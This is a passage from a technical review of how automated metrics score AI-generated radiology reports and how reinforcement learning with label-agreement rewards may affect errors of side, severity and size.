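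General text metrics seem to do worse. In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) altered reports on MRI scans of the lower spine, where placing a finding at the wrong disc is a serious error. They measured the effect on BERTScore, which compares words by their embeddings and so should tolerate synonyms.

| Change to the report | Fall in BERTScore |
|---|---|
| finding moved to another disc, such as from L4-L5 to L2-L3 | 5.3% |
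| one diagnosis replaced by another | 5.5% |
| negation added or removed | 6.6% |
| paraphrase | 6.6% |
| superficial restructuring, such as an added header or repeated sentences | 11.5% |

The paraphrase row is doubtful because the published example replaces "disc bulge" with "disc protrusion." A protrusion is a kind of herniation, and the same study counts swapping "herniation" and "bulge" as an error. The restructuring row is more reliable, and there the score fell about twice as much as it did for a wrong disc.

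The study also seems to have altered the references and then rescored generated reports against them, since it plots the results separately for two generators. Those generators named the affected discs with close to chance accuracy, so moving a finding in the reference would often have replaced one mismatch with another. The 5.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how much one wrong level would lower the score of an otherwise correct report.

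### Serious and harmless changes in ReEvalMed

The ReEvalMed test set of Li and colleagues covers more attributes. It has 400 pairs of a reference report and a rewrite in which the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed one aspect. Half of the rewrites contain a clinically serious error and half a harmless difference. Clinicians checked them all.

The pairs cover twelve aspects, including location, severity, and size or distance. Location and severity each have 30 serious and 30 harmless pairs, divided equally among wrong, added and omitted details. Size and distance together have ten serious and ten harmless pairs. One harmless location change replaces "left retrocardiac opacity" with an opacity "behind the heart on the left side." A harmless distance change puts a breathing tube within 0.9 cm of the carina instead of 1 cm.

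The table shows average scores out of 100, with serious errors before the slash and harmless changes after it. A good metric would give the serious errors lower scores. For location and severity, the table includes only the pairs with a wrong detail. AlignScore is a general-purpose metric that estimates whether one text supports another.

| Metric | Location | Severity | Size or distance |
|---|---|---|---|
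| Label F1 (CheXbert) | 99.9 / 95.4 | 95.4 / 94.6 | 94.4 / 95.0 |
| RadGraph F1 | 90.5 / 61.3 | 87.0 / 44.1 | 92.0 / 64.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 94.2 / 71.9 | 94.5 / 61.6 | 95.8 / 71.5 |
| AlignScore | 50.9 / 88.7 | 71.2 / 51.8 | 77.6 / 25.8 |
| GREEN | 66.6 / 78.2 | 74.0 / 60.0 | 83.9 / 90.0 |

Li and colleagues tested nine metrics, and all nine scored serious severity errors higher than harmless changes. For location, only AlignScore and GREEN correctly scored the harmless changes higher. For size and distance, only GREEN and label F1 did, and label F1 did so by less than a point.

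The test design partly explains these poor results. Li and colleagues kept plenty of unchanged text around the serious errors but cut many of the harmless pairs down to little more than the altered phrase, so that metrics wouldn't give the harmless pairs high scores merely for shared text. The unchanged text raises the scores of the serious errors, while rewording a short phrase can remove most of the overlap in a harmless pair. BLEU averaged exactly 0 for the harmless severity changes, as happens when two texts are too short to share a four-word sequence.

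A wrong order in this table is therefore weak evidence against a metric, but a correct order is stronger evidence for it because the bias favors the wrong order. This makes GREEN's result for location encouraging. Its result for severity could be due to the short pairs, a real weakness, or both.

Li and colleagues also ran a smaller test that avoids part of this problem by rewriting the same four references at five levels of error. On average, every metric scored the reports with one serious error higher than those with only harmless differences, such as "mild enlargement of the cardiac silhouette" for "mild cardiomegaly." The researchers attribute this to the harmless versions changing more of the text. Four references is a very small sample, and the serious errors weren't limited to attributes.

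### Catching errors without flagging everything

In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on ReEvalMed, reused the 400 pairs to test newer metrics. They measured the share of serious errors each metric flagged and the share of harmless changes it let pass. For metrics that produce a score, they chose the cutoff that made the lower of these two shares as high as possible. They also had eight language models list the differences in each pair and grade each one as serious or harmless. The last two rows of the table show the results for two of these models when they did both steps in a single call.

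| Metric | Serious errors flagged (%) | Harmless changes passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Label F1 (CheXbert) | 47.0 | 49.0 |
| GREEN | 53.5 | 41.5 |
| RadFact | 80.0 | 56.0 |
| FineRadScore | 86.5 | 68.5 |
| CRIMSON | 75.0 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5 | 42.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5 | 84.0 |

RadGraph F1 did worse than guessing because it usually gave serious errors higher scores than harmless changes. The uneven amounts of unchanged text would produce this result. The percentages also pool all twelve aspects, so they don't show how well any of these metrics handles side or size.

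Unlike label F1, most of the language models caught the serious errors but also flagged too many harmless changes. Seven of the eight flagged more than 90% of the serious errors, but only Claude Sonnet 4.5 let more than two thirds of the harmless changes pass. Using one call to find the differences and another to grade them didn't reliably help. It raised the share of harmless changes that GPT-5.1 let pass from 42.5% to 69.5%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 84.0% to 51.0%.

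Some of this apparent strictness may come from the scoring rule. Under the published formula, a harmless pair counts as passed only if the model lists at least one harmless difference and no serious ones. Taken literally, this formula would give no credit to a model that correctly found nothing wrong with a paraphrase.

Training can change the balance between catching serious errors and accepting harmless changes. Lu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 4,000 new pairs. In these pairs, shortening "left upper lobe nodule" to "pulmonary nodule", for example, counts as a serious error. Before training, the small model Qwen3-8B flagged 96.5% of the serious errors but accepted only 8.0% of the harmless changes. After training on the new pairs, its best results were 78.5% of serious errors flagged and 70.5% of harmless changes accepted.

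### RadJudge

Baharoon and colleagues, who developed CRIMSON, also wrote a test suite called RadJudge. It has 30 cases, three in each of ten categories. Each case contains several candidate reports, and three cardiothoracic radiologists had to agree on how the reports should rank. A metric passes if it ranks the reports the same way. If the radiologists considered the reports equivalent, the metric's scores for them must be within 0.01 of each other.

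| Cases passed | Label F1 (CheXbert) | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | CRIMSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location errors (of 3) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Measurement errors (of 3) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Paraphrases (of 3) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| All categories (of 30) | 8 | 5 | 10 | 30 |

Label F1 failed on location and measurement, as expected from its design. It probably passed two paraphrase tests for the same reason, since a metric that ignores details also ignores much harmless rewording.

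The suite has only three cases per category, so random guessing would pass a whole category one time in eight if each case had two candidates to rank. GREEN's three passes on location would be weak evidence alone, but they agree with the results of Prabhu and colleagues. CRIMSON's perfect score is hard to interpret because its developers wrote the cases and use some of them to illustrate the metric's principles. The score shows that CRIMSON follows those principles, but an independent suite would be a much better test.

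### Which changes are harmless?

The tests sometimes differ on what a metric should ignore. Baharoon and colleagues treat the difference between "small" and "tiny" as negligible, but *AgentsEval* (2026) gives almost the same edit, from "tiny lesion" to "small lesion," as an example of a mild change in meaning. A metric that ignored this edit would therefore be right only under the first scheme.

Rewording is also a practical problem because hospitals and radiologists have their own styles. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) rewrote references in other realistic styles. Radiologists rated the new version at least as realistic as the original in 445 of 480 comparisons. With most of the metrics, generators' average scores changed when the style of the reference changed. The metrics included CRIMSON and GREEN, which use a language model as the judge, so that approach doesn't remove the problem.

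### RadRef's altered inputs

RadRef (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) is a metric designed to work without a reference report. A vision-language model estimates from the X-ray how likely each of 69 findings is. The metric then compares these estimates with what the candidate report asserts or denies, giving more weight to findings relevant to the reason for the exam.

To check that RadRef's score depends on all of its inputs, the researchers swapped the inputs between patients. With the correct inputs, RadRef's agreement with radiologists was 4.1 standard deviations above its average with randomly swapped X-rays and 3.6 above its average with swapped reports. Swapping the reason for the exam had much less effect. RadRef preferred the radiologist's report to MAIRA-2's draft 2.7 percentage points more often with the correct reason than with a random reason, and the confidence interval (−0.7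 to 6.0) includes zero.

None of these tests changed a side, a severity or the position of a device. RadRef scores only whether findings are present, so moving an effusion from the right to the left would leave the score unchanged, as it does for label F1. Schwartz and colleagues list laterality and severity among the things the metric doesn't score.

In their study, two radiologists were instructed to record a wrong side, severity or position as an omission. The radiologists' omission counts therefore include errors that RadRef can't detect, which complicates the interpretation of its agreement with those counts (a Kendall's tau of 0.295, compared with 0.386 between the two radiologists).

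### Planted errors in CT reports

*RadMatch* introduced MetricEval-BodyCT, a test set of 100 reference reports, half for chest CT and half for CT of the abdomen and pelvis, with three candidate reports each. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote each candidate by rewriting the reference in another style and inserting up to seven errors, for a total of 1,072 across the set. Two radiologists then compared each candidate with its reference without knowing which errors had been inserted.

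The radiologists logged 1,582 errors over these 600 readings, with many errors counted twice. They tolerated rewording well. On the 16 candidates that had a new style but no planted errors, they logged three errors in 32 readings and considered none clinically significant. Ideally, a metric should tolerate rewording as well as they did.

Every planted error was meant to be significant, but the radiologists judged only 29% of the errors they logged to be significant. False findings made up more than half of the logged errors, and the radiologists considered 71% of these insignificant. Any test that uses errors written by a language model and relies on the intended labels without checking them could therefore penalize a metric for correctly treating an error as minor. ReEvalMed's clinicians reviewed its pairs, which helps, but blinded readers might still have labeled some of them differently.

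The researchers also compared each metric's overall score for a report with the number of errors of one type that the radiologists recorded in it. The table gives Kendall's tau, with signs set so that higher values mean better agreement.

| Type of error | Between two radiologists | RadFact | CRIMSON | RadMatch | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Severity | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
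| Measurement | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| False finding | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.16 |

The very low values for location, severity and measurement don't show that the metrics miss these errors. Each type makes up only 2% to 6% of the logged errors, and a candidate report with a wrong location usually contains other errors that affect the score more. The candidates differed in their number of location errors in only 20 of the 100 studies, and in their number of measurement errors in only 18.

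The published comparison uses only RadMatch's total count. A fairer test would compare the location errors RadMatch records with those the radiologists logged. The table does show that a single score for a whole CT report gives almost no information about how many locations or measurements are wrong.

### Radiologists check RadMatch's decisions

*RadMatch* also reports an audit of the metric's individual decisions, using drafts from real generators and some fixed normal reports instead of reports with planted errors. Three radiologists each reviewed 20 exams, covering 1,091 decisions in total. They confirmed 98.5% of the decisions about which findings match and 93.6% of the errors the metric had counted.

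The radiologists agreed much less with RadMatch about which errors were significant. Of the 100 errors RadMatch had called significant, they kept 75, downgraded 21 to insignificant and rejected four altogether. They also upgraded ten errors that RadMatch had called insignificant and added three that it had missed. The radiologists therefore counted 88 significant errors, of which RadMatch had called 75 significant.

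The attribute grades were even less reliable. RadMatch had graded 44 attribute differences as minor or major, and the radiologists changed 12 of those grades. The published percentages imply that they changed eight of 15 grades on abdominal CT scans and two of ten on chest X-rays. There are no separate results for side, location or severity, and 44 grades are too few to support many.

All of these confirmation rates may be somewhat high, because the radiologists saw RadMatch's decision before giving their own.

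## How often report generators get these details wrong

*RadMatch* scores 22 real generators, 10 on chest X-rays and 13 on CT scans, with one tested on both. Most of their errors are missed or invented findings, which is the best argument for judging generators by finding labels alone. The results for side, size and severity are harder to interpret because they cover only the findings a generator detected.

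### Missed and invented findings

The table shows significant errors per report for some of the generators on MIMIC-CXR and on Merlin-CT, a collection of abdominal CT scans. The normal template is a fixed report that lists everything as normal. Recall is the share of the reference's significant findings that the generator conveys without a major error.

| Dataset | Generator | Missed or misreported | Unsupported | Recall |
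|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXagent-2 | 1.45 | 0.63 | 0.493 |
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXOne | 1.48 | 0.78 | 0.482 |
| MIMIC-CXR | MAIRA-2 | 1.65 | 0.63 | 0.423 |
| MIMIC-CXR | MedGemma 27B | 2.09 | 1.22 | 0.271 |
| MIMIC-CXR | normal template | 2.48 | 0.05 | 0.131 |
| Merlin-CT | nnFoundationViT | 4.07 | 1.31 | 0.245 |
| Merlin-CT | Jolia | 4.79 | 0.97 | 0.113 |
| Merlin-CT | normal template | 5.34 | 0.00 | 0.010 |

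On MIMIC-CXR, only the top three of the ten generators made fewer significant errors than the template. CT generators did worse. Only two of 41 results on four CT datasets were clearly better than the template, and both were on CT-RATE.

Some of the invented findings seem to depend little on the image. Merlin, one of the CT generators, reported a hysterectomy (removal of the uterus) in 86% of the Merlin-CT exams whose reference report describes a prostate. On CT-RATE, CT-CHAT reported atelectasis in 57% of the exams whose reference report mentions it and in 49% of the others. NV-Reason-CT distinguished the two groups much better, reporting atelectasis in 47% and 11% of them, respectively.

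Label F1 and RadMatch can produce different rankings even when scoring only which findings are present. On CT-RATE, the template ranked third of 12 by RadMatch's count but last by label F1. F1 gives no credit for correctly stating that a finding is absent, so a report without abnormalities scores very low. An error count penalizes every false claim, so a report that makes none does fairly well.

### Accuracy on the details

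*RadMatch* then calculates the share of detected abnormal findings that had no major error on each attribute. For the leading models, diagnosis, which includes the abnormality's subtype, age and cause, was correct for 74% to 91% of these findings on MIMIC-CXR and 64% to 82% on Merlin-CT. Accuracy for extent and appearance was close to 100%. *RadMatch* plots its accuracies for side, location and severity on a chart but doesn't print the values.

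The Merlin-CT accuracies are less reliable than those for MIMIC-CXR because radiologists who audited the metric changed about half of the minor and major attribute grades on abdominal CT.

High accuracy on an attribute can also be misleading when the calculation includes findings that don't have that attribute. An enlarged heart, for example, has no side for a generator to get wrong. Suppose a generator detects 100 findings, of which 40 have a side, and gets eight of those sides wrong. Its accuracy for side is 92% over all 100 findings but only 80% over the 40 where an error was possible.

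Size is the exception, because *RadMatch* calculates size accuracy only where both reports give a size. For the findings that one CT model detected, the reference reports gave 1,852 sizes and the model gave only 13. Another model gave most of the sizes, but only 58% of those it gave were right. The errors are unlikely to be rounding differences, because the metric counts a size as wrong only if it differs from the reference by more than 20% and at least 2 mm.

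NV-Reason-CT also rarely states sizes. On CT-RATE, its recall was 38% for all significant findings but about 20% for those with a measurement in the reference. Recall was similarly low for changes since an earlier exam, which is less surprising because none of the generators in this test were given earlier exams. Not counting errors that concerned only such changes would have lowered any CT result by at most 0.11 errors per report.

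Lee and colleagues used SPEC-CXR to test CXRReportGen, MAIRA-2 and Med-Gemini on MIMIC-CXR. They sorted findings and diagnoses into 15 groups and charted the presence F1 and the accuracy of location, severity and comparison for each. Med-Gemini did best overall but was weaker than the others on bones and joints. Even the best model had a presence F1 below 0.2 in nine of the 15 groups, although it described location and severity relatively accurately throughout.

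The charts give no exact values for individual groups, and the language model used to produce them also makes mistakes, especially about comparisons. The charts do show that a generator can be poor at detecting a finding and still look good at describing it.

### Accuracy on easy findings

That combination results partly from scoring location and severity only for true positives. If precision and recall are both 0.2, F1 is 0.2 and four out of five reference findings are left out of the location score. Those that are included are probably the more obvious ones, which are also easier to describe.

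The effect can be large. Suppose the reference reports contain 1,000 findings with a stated side, of which 300 are obvious and 700 are subtle. Two generators each give the correct side for 98% of the obvious findings they report. The first reports no subtle findings, while the second reports 400 of them and gives the correct side for 80%.

| | Cautious generator | Bolder generator |
|---|---|---|
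| Findings reported | 300 | 700 |
| Correct side | 294 | 614 |
| Accuracy among reported findings | 98% | 88% |
| Correct side, as a share of all 1,000 | 29% | 61% |

The cautious generator appears ten points more accurate, although the two are equally accurate on the 300 findings that both report. The other generator scores lower only because it also reports harder findings. Comparing generators only on the findings that both detected would remove this effect, and RadMatch stores the records needed to do this.

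The model that stated 13 sizes is an extreme case. If all 13 were right, its accuracy would be 100%, but it would have given the correct size for only 0.7% of the 1,852 measured findings. RadMatch's charts leave out accuracies based on fewer than 20 findings, so they would exclude this one. The metric's main error count also includes omitted sizes for lesions that doctors track by size, so a generator can't avoid those errors by leaving out all measurements.

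### What radiologists found in generated reports

Radiologists can check a reported side or severity against the image instead of another report. In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2023), 16 radiologists corrected reports without knowing whether a radiologist or Google's generator Flamingo-CXR had written them. Two radiologists checked each report and, for every passage they disagreed with, recorded whether the finding, its location or its severity was wrong.

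Generated reports on abnormal MIMIC-CXR exams averaged 0.41 errors each: 0.27 wrong findings, 0.08 wrong locations and 0.06 wrong severities. Location and severity therefore made up about a third of the errors. The original radiologists' reports averaged 0.13 errors. Errors in the generated reports most often concerned the finding or its location, while those in the radiologists' reports more often concerned the finding or its severity.

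A third probably overstates the share of location and severity errors, because the form had no option for an omitted finding. If each generated report also omitted one finding, the share would fall to 10%. The category of wrong findings also included references to earlier exams, which the radiologists couldn't check because they saw only the current image. This has a smaller effect in the opposite direction, making the share too low.

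The mix of errors was different on abnormal exams from hospitals in India. Generated reports averaged 0.12 errors, slightly fewer than the radiologists' 0.15. Wrong findings accounted for 0.09 and wrong severity for 0.03, leaving almost none for location. Tanno and colleagues describe the Indian reports as less detailed and more templated than those in MIMIC-CXR, and a generator that learns to give fewer locations will also get fewer of them wrong.

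Other reading studies confirm that location errors occur but don't show how often. In *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, one radiologist read 100 reports by the generator RadVLM, noticed some findings on the wrong side, and considered these errors clinically consequential. The radiologists in *TransXplainRRG* also reported wrong locations, among other errors.

### Do missed and invented findings matter more?

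A defender of label F1 can argue that researchers should fix detection before side and severity, and that label F1 measures detection with little effort. The best generator on MIMIC-CXR conveys only 49% of the significant findings, and the best on Merlin-CT only 25%. If a report never mentions an effusion, it can't mislead a doctor about which side the effusion is on.

The argument is strong for CT, where generators miss most of the important findings. It is weaker for chest X-rays, because the missing 51% includes findings that were detected but described wrongly. RadMatch's recall excludes any finding with a major error, so an effusion reported on the wrong side lowers recall as much as an omitted one. If CheXagent-2's diagnostic accuracy was within the range for the leading models, it detected between 54% and 67% of the significant findings and misdiagnosed 5% to 17% of all significant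 findings. This is a rough estimate, because recall also covers important normal findings and diagnostic accuracy doesn't. Label F1 would catch some of the wrong diagnoses, because they would also change a finding label. But errors of side and severity would add to the number of findings described wrongly, and label F1 would miss those errors.

The balance also changes as detection improves. Suppose the references contain 100 findings and a generator gets a detail wrong for 15% of those it detects.

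| Detected | Missed | Detected with a wrong detail | Wrong details as a share of both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 7.5 | 13% |
| 70 | 30 | 10.5 | 26% |
| 90 | 10 | 13.5 | 57% |

The number of wrong details rises because there are more findings to describe, while the number of missed findings falls. If $d$ is the share of findings detected and $e$ the share of those with a wrong detail, wrong details outnumber missed findings when

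$$de > 1 - d, \quad\text{or}\quad d > \frac{1}{1+e}.$$

With $e$ = 0.15, this happens at a detection rate of 87%. Invented findings would lower all the shares in the table, but they should also become rarer as generators improve.

A generator that detects more findings may also describe them better, so $e$ may fall below 15%. But if the generator detects 90 findings, $e$ would have to fall to about 1.7% to keep wrong details at 13% of the errors. Alternatively, $e$ could rise, because the newly detected findings would tend to be the subtle ones.

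A reading study of MAIRA-X, the Mayo Clinic generator trained to report tubes and lines, provides some evidence of this shift. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists review generated and original reports for 600 exams, with three reviews per exam, and analyzed 561 of the exams. They report the results in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, a later version of their earlier paper. An omission was a whole missing sentence, and a sentence error was a mistake that a reviewer could fix by changing an existing sentence.

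| Reports with at least one | Original reports | MAIRA-X |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| Sentence error | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| Critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |

MAIRA-X's reports had omissions and sentence errors about equally often, whereas sentence errors were more common than omissions in the radiologists' reports. This fits the idea that errors in describing findings matter relatively more as reports get better. But sentence errors also include invented findings and wrong negations, and Sharma and colleagues don't count errors of side or severity separately, so we can't tell from the study how many of the sentence errors involve those details.

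Reporting a finding on the wrong side can do as much harm as missing it, because the report omits the real finding and adds a false one. Weng and colleagues note that such errors can lead to disability or death.

Label F1 can't show when these errors start to outnumber missed findings. In the example with 100 findings, label recall rises from 0.50 to 0.90 while the number of wrong details nearly doubles, and recall would rise by the same amount if every detail were correct.

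## Reinforcement learning when the reward is label agreement

A score that ignores side and severity is riskier as a training reward than as an evaluation metric, because the reward changes what the generator writes. In evaluation, such a score does little harm if researchers also report a finer one. Several groups now train generators with label F1, or a similar metric, as all or part of the reward.

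Reinforcement learning usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the generator learns to predict each next word of the radiologist's report. Fine-tuning penalizes predicting "left" where the radiologist wrote "right," but no more than it penalizes a mistake on "is" or "there." Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, argue that frequent phrases therefore crowd out rare but important findings, and they use a label-based reward to correct this.

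### How GRPO works

Most of these groups use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. For each image, GRPO takes four steps:

1. The generator writes several reports. It picks each word at random according to its own probabilities, so the reports differ.
2. A program calculates a reward for each report.
3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group. The result is the report's advantage.
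4. Training raises the probability of the words in reports with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

If the rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of report $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. Every word in a report gets the same advantage, whether or not it affected the reward.

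GRPO keeps the generator from changing too fast by limiting how much a single update can change a word's probability. To keep it from changing too far overall, many researchers also subtract a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the generator's word probabilities have moved from those of the starting model.

### Four reports on one effusion

Suppose the reference describes a moderate right pleural effusion and no other abnormality, and the generator samples four reports.

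| Report | Effusion | Label F1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | moderate, right | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | moderate, left | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | moderate, left | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | not mentioned | 0 | −1.73 |

The average reward is 0.75, and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{3(0.25)^2 + (0.75)^2}{4}} \approx 0.433.$$

The advantages are therefore 0.25/0.433 ≈ 0.58 and −0.75/0.433 ≈ −1.73. (Some programs divide by three instead of four in the standard deviation, which gives +0.5 and −1.5.)

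Training reinforces each wrong-side report exactly as much as the correct one. If only report 1 had earned a reward of 1, its advantage would have been +1.73, and the other three would each have had −0.58.

If all four reports mention the effusion, all the rewards are 1 and all the advantages are 0. The generator then learns nothing about the side from this group, even if every report names the wrong one. This happens more often as the generator gets better at detection.

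Such groups are already common. When Lu and colleagues drew exams at random, 35.5% of the groups had identical rewards. They reduced this to 16.9% by sampling ten reports per exam beforehand and favoring exams whose finding labels varied between reports. This saves computation, but it disfavors exams whose reports differ only in details that the labels don't record. If all ten reports mention an effusion and five put it on the wrong side, the labels don't vary, so the exam is less likely to be chosen for training.

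When a report has several findings, a label reward can even favor the wrong side. Suppose the reference has a right effusion and atelectasis. One candidate reports only the right effusion and gets a label F1 of 0.67. Another reports a left effusion and atelectasis and gets a label F1 of 1. If these are the only two candidates in the group, their advantages are −1 and +1. Training then makes "left" more likely and "right" less likely, because "left" was in the report with more correct labels.

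### Would training make the details worse?

The formula for a label reward doesn't directly depend on whether side and severity are correct, since many different reports share the same labels. Training won't necessarily make these details worse, because the generator learned to describe them during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning might not affect that ability.

The KL penalty gives a theoretical reason to expect this. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model writes report $y$, the generator that best balances the reward against the penalty has

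$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Two reports with the same labels get the same reward, so training doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose that, for one image, the starting model puts the effusion on the correct side 60% of the time, puts it on the wrong side 10% of the time and misses it 30% of the time. With a small $\beta$, the misses almost disappear, the correct side rises to 86% and the wrong side rises to 14%. Among reports that mention the effusion, the side is correct as often as before, but more reports have the wrong side because the generator now mentions effusions it used to miss.

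Actual training only approximates this ideal, and some researchers leave the penalty out. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) set $\beta$ to 0 because they didn't want to keep the generator close to a starting model they had trained on noisy synthetic text. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective favors one side of the body over the other.

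The choice of side can then drift. Suppose that once the generator starts describing an effusion, it writes "right" with probability $p$. In a group where $n$ reports mention the effusion, $k$ of them write "right," and all $n$ have the advantage $a$, the update pushes the generator toward "right" in proportion to

$$a(k - np).$$

On average, $k$ equals $np$, so the pushes average to zero, but in any one group $k$ usually differs from $np$. In the example with four reports, $n = 3$ and $k = 1$. If $p$ was 0.5, the push is 0.58 × (1 − 1.5) = −0.29, so "right" becomes slightly less likely by chance. Over many updates, such pushes could add up to a real change, and a label reward would not correct it. A KL penalty would pull the probability back toward its starting value.

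Brevity may also cause some of the loss, because dropping details doesn't lower a label reward. The standard GRPO objective can favor short reports because it averages over the words in each report. With an advantage of 0.58, each word gets a push of 0.058 in a ten-word report but only about 0.015 in a forty-word one. But Zhang, Malon and colleagues (2025) note in *EditGRPO* that the same averaging penalizes long incorrect reports too lightly, so the net effect on length could go either way. Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every word in the group equal weight.

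Settling the question would require counting errors of side, severity and position before and after training, using only findings that both versions of the model report. None of the studies discussed below made this comparison, so their evidence is indirect.

### DEER

The clearest before-and-after figures for a reward that consists only of label F1 come from DEER, a method by Lu and colleagues. They fine-tuned a small vision-language model on MIMIC-CXR, then trained it by reinforcement learning with groups of eight generated reports. CheXbert labeled each report, and the reward was the F1 between those labels and the reference report's labels. In some runs they added BLEU-2, which measures the overlap of single words and word pairs, to the reward. All the reinforcement learning runs in this table used 20% of the training exams.

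| Training | Precision | Recall | Label F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.441 | 0.386 | 0.385 | 0.094 |
| Label F1 as the only reward | 0.486 | 0.617 | 0.514 | 0.046 |
| Label F1 and BLEU-2 from the start | 0.481 | 0.615 | 0.510 | 0.081 |
| Label F1 first, BLEU-2 added later | 0.493 | 0.614 | 0.516 | 0.097 |

When label F1 was the only reward, it rose by a third and BLEU-4 fell by half, so the wording moved away from the radiologists'. Omitting the side or severity of a finding would lower BLEU-4, but so would harmless rewording or a change in length, and the drop doesn't show which happened. Later, adding BLEU-2 to the reward restored BLEU-4 without reducing label F1, so the generator could name more findings while staying close to the radiologists' wording.

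Most of the gain in label F1 came from recall, so the trained generator has more details to get right.

Lu and colleagues also scored some runs with GREEN and RadGraph F1, which respond to at least some errors of detail. They didn't score the supervised model this way, so there is no comparison on these metrics from before and after reinforcement learning. The table compares plain GRPO with their own methods, which give some words more weight than others. All four runs started with label F1 as the reward and added BLEU-2 later.

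| Method | Exams used | Label F1 | GREEN | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 100% | 0.507 | 0.261 | 0.246 |
| GRPO with word weights | 100% | 0.516 | 0.311 | 0.289 |
| GRPO | 20% | 0.502 | 0.278 | 0.262 |
| DEER (word weights and selected exams) | 20% | 0.516 | 0.258 | 0.231 |

The two best generators tie on label F1, but one scores much higher on GREEN and RadGraph F1. Both were trained with the same reward but on different amounts of data, so the gap can't be attributed to the reward.

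The comparison between the two 20% runs is more worrying, because DEER raised label F1 by 0.014 but lowered GREEN by 0.020 and RadGraph F1 by 0.031. The word weights alone probably didn't cause these drops, since they improved all three scores when the generator trained on every exam. Choosing exams for their varied labels may have contributed, but the paper doesn't test this separately.

The word weights in these runs come from CheXbert. A word in a generated report gets more weight the more strongly a small change to it would affect CheXbert's scores for the findings in the reference. This should favor "effusion" over "right," because the correct label doesn't depend on the side. No weight falls below 1, however, so "right" still gets at least the usual training signal.

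Lu and colleagues also tried giving more weight to words that are rare within the group, partly because such words often describe location or severity. In the four-report example, "right" would get extra weight because it occurs in only one report. But this would make "right" more likely only because report 1 has the correct labels. A wrong side that occurred in only one report would get the same boost if that report had the correct labels.

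CheXbert therefore supplies the reward, the word weights and the final label F1. Some of the improvement could come from learning phrases that CheXbert labels easily rather than from better detection.

### When training collapses

Guo and colleagues had much less success with a label reward. They report that training consistently collapsed early when the reward was label F1, calculated with the older CheXpert rules. They give no scores for these runs, but they attribute the collapse to label F1 varying too much between reports on the same image, which makes the updates unstable.

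This explanation is incomplete, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89 give the same advantages as 1, 1, 1 and 0, so larger differences in reward don't produce larger advantages. Lu and colleagues also look for exams with varied rewards, which they consider more informative, and their training didn't collapse.

The division itself may harm training by exaggerating tiny differences. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a reward that added label F1 to two finer metrics. The supervised model's micro label F1 was 0.514. It fell to 0.478 after training with the division and rose to 0.547 after training without it.

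Zhang and colleagues also describe how training can fail. Because normal exams are common, a generator can get a decent average reward by reporting no abnormality. Once it does this for every image, all the reports in a group get the same reward and training stops making progress. When the researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning, the generator often wrote generic normal reports, which omit both the findings and their details, and its micro label F1 was only 0.138.

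Guo and colleagues compared two other rewards that did work.

| Reward | Label F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.474 | 0.118 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.480 | 0.123 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.506 | 0.143 |

Rewarding word overlap (BLEU-4) improved label F1 more than rewarding RadGraph F1 did. Guo and colleagues explain this by showing that BLEU-4 and label F1 often rank the same reports higher. Before reinforcement learning, advantages computed from the two metrics had the same sign in 75.6% of cases, and the same report out of four scored highest on both in 61.9%. They criticize RadGraph F1 for rewarding lists of medical words. In their example, a jumble of repeated words scores 0.750, while a readable and accurate report scores 0.500.

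BLEU-4 can also penalize a wrong side, a benefit that Guo and colleagues don't discuss. If the reference is "There is a moderate right pleural effusion," changing "right" to "left" lowers BLEU-4 from 1 to 0.49. Suppose reports 1 to 3 in the earlier example used this sentence, each with its own side, and report 4 shared no words with it. The advantages would be about +1.43 for the correct report, −0.01 for each wrong-side report and −1.40 for the report without an effusion. Training would reinforce only the correct report. However, harmless rewording could lower BLEU-4 just as much as a wrong side.

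Two examples in the paper fit this. In one, the generator reported a consolidation in the left lower lobe before reinforcement learning and an opacity in the right lower lung afterward, as the radiologist had. In the other, its description of the heart changed from "moderate" enlargement to "mildly" enlarged, which was also correct. But both examples were hand-picked, and the reward was BLEU-4, so they aren't evidence of how a label reward would perform.

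The KL penalty mattered even with BLEU-4. Without it, the average reward fell toward zero early in training. The best checkpoint from that run had a label F1 of 0.463, slightly lower than at the start of training.

### Shorter reports

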